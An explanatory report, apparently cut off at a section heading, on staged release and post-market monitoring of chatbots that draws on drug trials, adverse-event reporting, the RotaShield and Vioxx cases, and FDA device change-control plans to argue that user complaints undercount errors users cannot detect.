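# Staged deployment and post-market monitoring of general-purpose conversational AI

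## What do staged deployment and post-market monitoring mean for a chatbot?

Staged deployment means releasing a product to successively larger or less protected groups of people, and deciding after each step whether to widen the release, hold it or stop it. Post-market monitoring means systematically collecting and analysing evidence about a product after its release. Makers of medicines and aircraft do both because their customers cannot test the products they depend on. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini face a similar problem, because people ask these chatbots about almost anything, including questions where they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

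Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot gives a fluent, friendly answer that a few days of ibuprofen is fine as long as he takes it with food. That is wrong, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. He takes the ibuprofen, his knee improves, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. He may never bleed, or he may bleed two weeks later without him or the hospital connecting it to the chatbot. In both cases, the company's records show a satisfied user and no complaint.

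The man's case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an explanation to an answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Reliance on wrong answers fell when the answer came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Users may then ask for evidence, dispute the answer or move on, and according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), researchers still poorly understand how that choice depends on what the answer contains. The man's case is an example of an undetected error, meaning a wrong or harmful answer that the user does not recognise as such when it matters.

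A company might release a new chatbot version to its own staff, then to one user in a hundred, then to everyone. Between these steps it needs a stage gate, which is the evidence it must have before opening the next stage. For example, it might widen the release only after pharmacists have read 2,000 answers about medicines and found fewer than an agreed number of dangerous ones. Without gates, the release would widen on schedule regardless of the evidence. If a gate were based on user ratings, the warfarin answer would count in favor of widening the release.

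Monitoring starts earlier than the phrase "post-market" suggests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, dates it from when a system is in "at least partial working operation". By that definition, monitoring includes the first outside users, and what happens to them can inform the decision on whether to move to the next stage. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of monitoring that worked. Reports to VAERS, a US database of suspected vaccine side effects, helped to reveal cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. But doctors can diagnose myocarditis, and a recent injection is a more obvious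 thing for them to ask about than a recent conversation with a chatbot.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by whether and when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting a product before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer can determine only later. Clothes are a standard example of a search good and wine of an experience good (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

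Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer whose car needs only a motor adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the customer cannot tell that the work was unnecessary.

Chatbot users seldom pay for a single answer, so the moment that matters is when they act on it. Code that fails to run is then close to a search good, because the programmer tries it, gets an error message and loses only a few minutes. A recipe is an experience good, because the cook has to make the dish and taste it to judge the recipe. An answer about whether a clause in a tenancy agreement is enforceable, or whether two medicines can be taken together, is a credence good for most people. They cannot tell whether it is right by reading it, and often cannot tell from what happens afterwards. A bad clause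 does no damage until there is a dispute, and a dangerous combination of drugs does not hurt everyone who takes it.

The subject of an answer does not alone determine which class of good it is. Code can run perfectly and still expose its users' passwords. Vegetables preserved according to a recipe can taste good but be unsafe to store. A pharmacist would have spotted the warfarin mistake at once, so for her the same answer is a search good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer similarly note that patients with medical training may be able to judge for themselves whether a treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

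Even users who can check a chatbot's answers do not always do so. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* recounts the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which attorneys submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up, although any lawyer can look up a court decision, and a federal court sanctioned them. Ordinary users do not seem more careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who had turned to AI for legal advice. A minority compared the answers of several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Others relied only on the advice's lawyer-like form and the reassurance it gave. People who discuss their legal problems on a public forum are probably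 not typical, and if anything I expect they get more second opinions than most.

### Why complaints are weak evidence

When buyers cannot judge a product, someone else has to judge it for them. A patient who recovers cannot know whether the tablet helped, because he never sees what would have happened without it. A trial can measure the tablet's effect by comparing many treated patients with untreated ones. Weidinger and colleagues note that clinical trials also proceed in stages to limit the risk to vulnerable patients, and that aircraft designers run simulations before anyone flies. Other protections influence the seller's motives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the physician's oath and its counterpart in law, warranties, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which stops doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe.

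Competition alone may not drive out bad sellers. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market whose customers lack the expertise to assess a service before or after buying it, and found no equilibrium free of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach a more hopeful result, but only under several conditions, one of which is that customers can verify which service they received or that a liability rule protects them from an inadequate one.

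Both models concern a seller who knows more than the buyer and may exploit that advantage. But when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the company usually does not know it is wrong either. Removing the temptation to cheat would therefore not be enough, because somebody would still have to find out how often the answers are wrong.

Counting complaints is the cheapest way to try. For a justified complaint to arrive, the answer must be wrong, the user must notice, and the user must take the trouble to report it. So, leaving aside complaints about correct answers:

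complaints = answers × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users notice × share of noticed errors that users report

In a hypothetical example, an old version of a chatbot gets 300 out of 10,000 answers wrong. Users notice 200 of these errors and report a tenth of those, which makes 20 complaints. A new version gets 400 wrong, but its errors are subtler. Users notice only 50 and, reporting at the same rate, make 5 complaints. Complaints have fallen by three quarters even though errors have risen by a third, so a manager who watches only complaints will conclude that the new version is much better.

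Users notice nearly every fault in a search good, so complaints follow the error rate reasonably well as long as people's willingness to report stays the same. With a credence good, they notice only a small share of faults, and that share can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as more polished prose. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a credence good has few faults, but complaints are still worth reading because a single credible one can expose a fault that nobody thought to test for.

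### One product, a billion users

A conversational model is a general-purpose AI model that answers people in dialogue on almost any subject. It is built on a large language model, a very large set of numbers tuned in training, first to continue text from an enormous collection and then to give helpful replies. The provider, the company that trains the model and offers it to the public, typically runs many identical copies on servers it controls. Because the copies are identical, an error about warfarin in one model version can mislead anyone who asks about the drug, while a pharmacist with the same mistaken belief misleads only the customers of one pharmacy.

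OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. On 28 October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives this as a monthly figure, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly figure.

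A "user" is not necessarily one person, either. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. According to the footnote, the count used accounts for people who had signed in and browser cookies for everyone else, so someone with two accounts could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. A provider can count answers far more precisely than it can count people, so it can calculate errors per answer more easily than the number of people harmed. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 1.2 billion users each asked one question a week, a fault in one answer per million would mean 1,200 faulty answers every week.

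The same question can also get different answers. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the substance does too. If a model gives the dangerous warfarin answer one time in fifty, a tester who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing only safe answers.

Chatbots also change quickly. Jewiss (2026) reported in *Everything OpenAI Announced At DevDay 2026, Including Its Muse Alternative* that OpenAI announced an update to its GPT-6 Sol model on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's own list of more than 20 announcements that day also included GPT-6 Astra. A provider can alter a chatbot's behaviour without touching the model, by changing its standing instructions, its search tools or the filters around it.

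### Six conditions behind a staging rule

Industries have different rules for deciding when to widen a release, but these rules rely on some or all of six conditions. Even if a provider copies a rule faithfully, the rule may fail where its conditions do not hold.

| Condition | What it requires | A typical tablet | A conversational model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed product | The next group gets what the last group tested | Same ingredients, same dose | Answers vary, and the provider can change the model at any time |
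| A stated use | The maker specifies a purpose and a population | One illness, a defined group of patients | Almost any question from almost anyone |
| A countable outcome | Different observers would count the same events | Deaths, strokes, hospital stays | "Wrong answer" needs a definition for each subject |
| Someone able to see the error | A person with the knowledge and the opportunity to notice | Often a doctor or a laboratory | Often not the user |
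| Time to observe | The stage outlasts the usual delay before harm appears | Follow-up over months or years | Harm may come much later, out of the provider's sight |
| The power to withdraw | Somebody can stop further use | A recall from pharmacies and homes | The provider can switch versions on its own servers |

Most of these differences are matters of degree. Regulators call a product's stated purpose and population its intended use, and doctors prescribe some medicines outside it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that people use other products, from drugs to personal computers, in unplanned ways, but they argue that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose, which leaves testers without a precise target.

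Outcomes are hard to count partly because several different things could be counted. In the warfarin case, one could count wrong answers, people who followed them, or people who bled. Only the wrong answers are sure to be in the provider's records, and someone still has to recognise them. A pharmacist could do that in seconds, but the condition that someone can see the error is met only when a person with that training reads the conversation.

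The longer a deployment stage lasts, the more likely the provider is to replace the model being observed. A flaw in a contract drafted by a chatbot may surface only years later, when the parties have a dispute. A provider that waited that long would have good evidence about a model it had long since replaced. Shorter stages avoid this problem, but they can catch only harms that show up quickly.

A chatbot provider can withdraw a product more easily than a drug maker can. It can roll back a released version, replacing it with an earlier one, without having to collect anything from users. It cannot do this for models that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. A rollback also does not help people who have already acted on a wrong answer. Just as a car maker can write to the owners of a faulty car, a chatbot provider could in principle write to the users who received a faulty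 answer, but only if it had kept the conversations and someone had found the error in them.

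## How do medicines go from first trials to mass use?

Medicines nearly meet all six conditions behind a staging rule, yet harmful ones have passed every test and reached millions of people. A chatbot provider that copied the medical stages would also copy their gaps in detecting harm, so the failures deserve as much attention as the rules.

### From animals to thousands of patients

Developers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, they must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, before giving the drug to people. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and a written plan for each trial. Reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can delay or stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold if, for example, the volunteers would face an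 unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on how to improve the trial.

Trials in people run in phases, for which FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Share of drugs moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | How much of the drug can the body tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that it works, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
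| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | What else emerges in wider use? | – |

The first people to take a drug face a particular risk, because animals do not always react as humans do. In London in March 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, and within hours all six men were critically ill with failing organs, though they survived. European guidance now advises researchers to dose one volunteer and wait before dosing the next, so even phase 1 can have stages.

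Phase 2 trials are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. They mainly help researchers choose doses and plan phase 3. In phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment.

According to FDA figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The trade group BIO tracked drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found more failures in the early phases and fewer in phase 3, but still only about 8% were approved. Developers had considered all these drugs promising enough to test in people, so a developer's confidence in a new product is evidently a poor substitute for a trial.

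Even a large phase 3 trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74% chance that none of them will develop liver failure. If three million people take the drug after approval, about 300 will develop it. Trials also end after a few years at most, and they tend to leave out people who are frail, pregnant or taking many other medicines.

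### Who can stop a trial early?

Doctors in a drug trial usually do not know which patients are taking the drug, so they cannot tell whether it is killing people. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results as they come in and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, these experts are often the only people who can see the accumulating results by treatment group.

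A data monitoring committee advises the trial's sponsor, which makes the final decision. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials FDA Draft Guidance Released* (2024) explains that US regulations require a committee in only one special case. For most trials, the practice is therefore based on guidance and custom. FDA proposed fuller guidance in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

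Committees normally agree on stopping rules before they see any results. Without such rules, repeated checks would make false positives more likely. If a committee checks a useless drug five times, using the usual 5% significance standard each time, there is about a 14% chance that the drug will seem to have an effect at least once. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because stopping by mistake does not harm patients equally in the two cases.

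The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a monitoring board can detect harm from drugs that doctors already prescribe. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, and many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives. The trial enrolled only patients whose heartbeats had responded to treatment. In April 1989, its monitoring board recommended stopping the two drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

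The drugs improved patients' heart traces but increased deaths. Doctors who judged the drugs by the traces alone would have concluded that they worked. Researchers found the problem because they counted deaths and had a comparison group. Judging a chatbot by its users' ratings carries a similar risk, because ratings could improve while more important outcomes get worse.

### What does approval cover?

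Regulators can consider a medicine safe even if it kills some of the people who take it. RAPS's *The Limits of Risk and the Concept of the REMS* quotes FDA guidance under which a product is safe if it has an appropriate balance of benefit and risk "for the intended population and use". A chemotherapy drug that damages the heart can meet this standard for leukaemia but would not for headaches. Regulators therefore need a stated use to weigh a drug's harms against its benefits.

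Under FDA's guide, a company should have adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell a drug. Since 1997, however, US law has allowed the agency to accept one trial with supporting evidence. The company may have to keep studying the drug after approval. FDA can order further studies of a serious risk, and European regulators can require a post-authorisation safety study.

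In some cases, companies can also sell a drug first and prove its benefit later. Under accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992, a company can win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do live longer or feel better. This makes sense for people who may die before the full evidence is available, but the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly once the drug is on sale.

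Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, shows how long it can take to reverse an early approval. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

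Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them. FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases on the basis of another substitute measure. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still waiting. Under a law passed in December 2022, FDA can require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which puts pressure on the company while it is still seeking that approval.

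### Restricted release

Regulators have options between refusing a drug and letting any doctor prescribe it. One is the American Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme of safeguards for a drug with a serious known risk. Some programmes only inform doctors of the risk. Others, according to the FDA, require prescribers and pharmacists to be certified, or require proof of a "safe use condition", such as a monthly laboratory test, before the patient gets the drug. For example, patients who can become pregnant need regular negative pregnancy tests to get the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. In late 2014 there were about 75 of these programmes, and 39 of them did more than provide information, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors.

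Regulators can also remove restrictions. For years, American pharmacists could dispense clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, only through a programme that tracked patients' blood counts. FDA ended the programme in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer necessary and was making it harder for patients to get the drug. The agency still recommends the blood tests.

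European regulators have a milder option, which is to ask everybody to watch a medicine more closely without restricting access to it. A black inverted triangle in a medicine's leaflet means that it is under additional monitoring. The European Medicines Agency's *List of medicines under additional monitoring* covers medicines with new active substances, new biological medicines, those with a required safety study, and those approved conditionally or in exceptional circumstances. For new substances and biological medicines, the triangle normally lasts five years. In July 2026 the agency added eight medicines and removed five whose monitoring period had ended.

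The triangle is meant to make people report more side effects, but there is little evidence that it does. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) describes a comparison of reporting on 11 medicines in the year before and the year after they were added to the list. Among five medicines with new substances, the trend in reports rose for two and did not change significantly for the other three. Among six listed because of a required study, it fell for three and did not change for three. Eleven medicines are too few to settle whether the triangle increases reporting, which also changes for other reasons.

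The agency had also surveyed 2,918 people, and 88% of them said they would definitely or probably report a reaction to a medicine with the triangle. But only 30% of the patients had ever seen the symbol with its explanation, compared with 83% of the pharmacists. Just over a third of all respondents showed an acceptable understanding of it. The survey was open to anyone and regulators had publicised it, so awareness in the general population is probably lower. A provider that puts "check important information" under every answer faces the same problem, because users may overlook or misunderstand the warning.

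### Reports of suspected harm

Once a medicine is on sale, much of the information about its harms comes from spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm from patients, doctors and companies. FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year, on everything from vaccines to pet food, in seven databases. In March 2026 it began moving them into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. FDA staff also read individual reports on certain drugs every week for three years after approval, rather than waiting for totals to build up, according to Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety*.

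Most harm never reaches these databases. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study had searched intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or general practice, so the reviewers could calculate how many had gone unreported. The median share unreported was 94%. For serious or severe reactions, the median across five hospital-based studies was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian figure for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin dies and peels off in sheets. Of 674 cases over six years, 4% reached the national reporting programme. These patients were unmistakably ill, so the other cases were missed because no one linked the illness to a drug or no one filled in the form.

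The missing share varies, so analysts can't correct every count by multiplying by 17, as they could if it were always 94%. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared reports to the FDA with the number of events expected from how widely doctors prescribed each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44% depending on the event.

Uneven reporting can distort comparisons between products. Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, searched the health records of the Valencia region of Spain for cases of this nerve disorder within 42 days of a Covid-19 vaccination. They found 69, of which doctors and patients had reported only 19. They had reported 61% of the cases that followed the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines, but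 only 16% of those that followed the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA. Regulators had already listed the disorder as a possible side effect of the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines, which probably made doctors quicker to suspect them. When all cases are counted, the disorder was almost three times as frequent per dose after those two vaccines as after the messenger RNA ones, but the 19 reported cases alone would have given a ratio of 11.

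Companies can also fail to report harms. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, but an FDA letter to Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, cited three unreported deaths (PharmTech, March 2026).

Despite all this, individual reports are the most common source of new safety information in drug labels after approval, according to FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics Adverse Event Reporting*. But they need a lot of sifting. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records nearly 1.8 million reports to the European database in 2025. From these and other sources, such as medical journals, the agency's staff picked out 1,201 potential signals for detailed review. A signal is a pattern that suggests a new or increased harm and calls for investigation. Staff passed 33 to the agency's safety committee, and national regulators supplied another 27. By the end of the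 year, 26 of those 60 had led to new warnings or advice in the product information. One signal still under investigation was that the diabetes and obesity drug tirzepatide might weaken the effect of warfarin.

### The proportional reporting ratio

No one can read 1.8 million reports and see every pattern in them, so regulators use statistics to decide where to look. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event with the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. Take a made-up database:

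| | Liver injury | Any other event | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (30/1,000) / (1,000/200,000) = 0.03/0.005 = 6

Liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about drug X and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule for flagging a drug and a side effect, which requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Drug X meets all three criteria, with 30 reports and a chi-square of about 117. A clinician then reads the reports to see whether the timing makes sense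 and whether something else, such as alcohol or hepatitis, explains the injuries.

A PRR of 6 does not mean that drug X makes liver injury six times as likely. The table does not include the number of people who took the drug. If 10,000 people took it, the 30 reports amount to 3 per 1,000 users, and if 10 million did, to 3 per million. The PRR is 6 in both cases. FDA warns users of its database that they cannot calculate how often an event occurs from the reports, and that a report does not establish that the drug caused the event.

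The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. Suppose a newspaper article prompts 2,000 people to report that drug X made them feel sick. The 30 liver injuries now make up 1% of the drug's reports, so the PRR falls from 6 to 2. A chatbot provider that tracked the share of complaints about medical answers would see a similar fall if users started complaining about the chatbot's tone.

The PRR has a reasonable record as a screening tool. In a study of 191 products, EMA applied it to old reports to see whether regulators could have started investigating side effects sooner. According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, screening could have detected important problems earlier in about 54% of cases. Statistical screening also produces false alarms, each of which takes up an expert's time.

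### RotaShield

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The FDA licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

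By 7 July 1999, the vaccine reporting system VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. On its own, that number proved nothing. Parents and doctors had given infants about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 infants in 100,000 develop the condition each year anyway. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore:

1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

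So the number of reports was roughly what coincidence alone would produce. But officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew that doctors report only a fraction of cases, so 15 reports probably meant many more. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early results from health records in California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, although they were based on few cases. On 16 July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

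A larger investigation by Murphy and colleagues (2001) confirmed the suspicion by comparing 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. They found that the risk rose about 22-fold between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Detecting this rare harm, in a vaccine that had passed its trials, had taken less than eleven months.

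### Vioxx

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis. Its selling point was being gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients, confirmed this in 2000. The trial also found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protecting patients or Vioxx was harming them.

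The APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, compared the drug with a placebo. Among its 2,586 patients, those on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval and after some 80 million people had taken it.

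In that trial, Vioxx caused about 72 extra events per 10,000 patients per year. RotaShield caused one or two per 10,000 infants. The harm from Vioxx was at least thirty times as common but took five times as long to establish, because heart attacks are common even without the drug. On the trial's figures, 1,000 patients taking Vioxx for a year would have about 15 of these events, of which about 8 would have happened anyway. No doctor can tell which ones the drug caused. When a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, his doctor will think first of his blood pressure and smoking. Intussusception is rare enough to stand out, and it occurred within days of a vaccination whose date was on record.

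Wrong answers from chatbots will often cause harm the way Vioxx did, by making common problems more common. People already miss legal deadlines, mix medicines and make bad investments without chatbots, so anyone who sees only individual cases would not notice a moderate increase.

### Searching health records

Detecting an increase in a common event requires counts of everyone exposed and everyone harmed, plus a comparison group. Active surveillance gets this information from existing records instead of waiting for reports. The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large health-care organisations, whose records show which patients received a vaccine, when, and what illnesses followed. In 2007, after the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress directed FDA to build a similar system for medicines, which became Sentinel. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own data,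 converted to a common format. FDA sends them all the same analysis program, and they run it and send back mainly summary results, so patients' full records stay with them.

Researchers could detect the danger of Vioxx from records of this kind. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues (2005) studied 1.4 million members of the Californian health plan Kaiser Permanente who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. Serious heart disease was 59% more likely among current users of Vioxx than among users of celecoxib, a similar drug. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between the two drugs because it applies the risks found in trials to the whole country.

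Newer rotavirus vaccines show how small a risk such systems can find. After RotaShield, the makers of RotaTeq and Rotarix each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and found no increase in intussusception. Yih and colleagues (2014) then used a vaccine programme within Sentinel to compare intussusception rates in the weeks just after vaccination with rates in the same infants later. They estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq. Regulators kept the vaccine on the market because it prevents far more hospital stays than it causes.

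Monitoring patient records can also dispel a false alarm, but it can be too reassuring. After FDA approved dabigatran, an alternative to warfarin, in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), all at FDA, checked the records in Sentinel's pilot version and found that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of warfarin. They suggested that doctors report bleeding more readily for a new drug than for one they have used for decades. But their analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. Graham and colleagues (2015) compared closely matched patients in Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, and found that those taking dabigatran had fewer bleeds in the brain but more in the gut than those taking warfarin.

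All these systems depend on linked records of the exposure and the harm. A pharmacy records the prescription and a hospital records the heart attack, under numbers that can be matched to the same patient. When a patient takes ibuprofen with warfarin on a chatbot's advice, the hospital may record the bleed and perhaps the ibuprofen, but the conversation stays on the chatbot provider's servers.

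## How do other regulated industries widen use step by step?

Some regulators of medical software, aircraft and driverless cars widen a product's use gradually as it builds up a safety record. Regulators in these industries also need rules for deciding which changes require new evidence, because makers keep changing their products, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same after approval.

### Medical devices that change after approval

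Besides drugs, FDA regulates medical devices, including software that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall into the middle class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and their makers usually have to show only that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that later changes the device significantly generally has to apply again, which is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its software every few months.

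A predetermined change control plan can spare the maker those later applications. The maker describes future changes in its application for the device, and FDA approves them in advance. FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them a clear legal basis in December 2022. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a plan should list the specific changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks.

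Suppose a company sells software that finds broken bones in X-rays. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on more X-rays, accept images from another brand of machine, or improve results for a group of patients within the approved population. The plan could not allow the software to start looking for tumours, because that would be a new intended use. FDA also recommends keeping the list of planned changes short and limited to those the company can test.

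The company has to set the tests and the pass marks before it makes a change. It should test on images that are new to the software, generally from hospitals that did not supply the training images. If a retrained version falls short of the pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan. A significant change will probably need a new application if it is not in the plan or if the company makes it by a different method. Most changes to the plan itself will probably need one too. A company that departs from its plan risks making the device illegal to sell.

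Another rule limits how far products can drift through a series of small changes. A company that claims its new device is equivalent to an older one with a change plan must compare the new device with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan. Otherwise, changes FDA had never examined in finished form could become the standard for the next product.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for an app called UpDoc describes a plan for updating the app. Patients with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar to UpDoc by voice or text, and it tells them how much insulin to take under a treatment plan set by their doctor. Under the update plan, the company may add newly approved insulins, new languages and new ways to import readings, and it may raise the maximum dose that a doctor can set. The updated software must pass all its automated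 tests, and the same inputs must still always give the same dose.

A 100% pass mark is practical for UpDoc because a computer can check a dose calculation. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a language model handles the app's conversation but not its dosing. No one could write down every acceptable reply to every question about diabetes, so a similar standard for the conversation would be much harder to define.

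FDA can also order companies to study devices already on sale. Section 522 of US device law allows this for, among others, devices whose failure would probably cause serious harm and devices that stay in the body for more than a year. In January 2012 FDA used it for vaginal mesh, which surgeons implanted to support organs that had slipped out of place. The mesh had reached the market through the equivalence route, and patients later reported pain, bleeding and mesh cutting through tissue. Most manufacturers stopped selling it for this operation rather than do the studies. FDA moved it into the highest risk class in 2016 and ordered the remaining companies to stop selling it in April 2019, more than seven years after the first study orders.

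### FDA policy on generative AI

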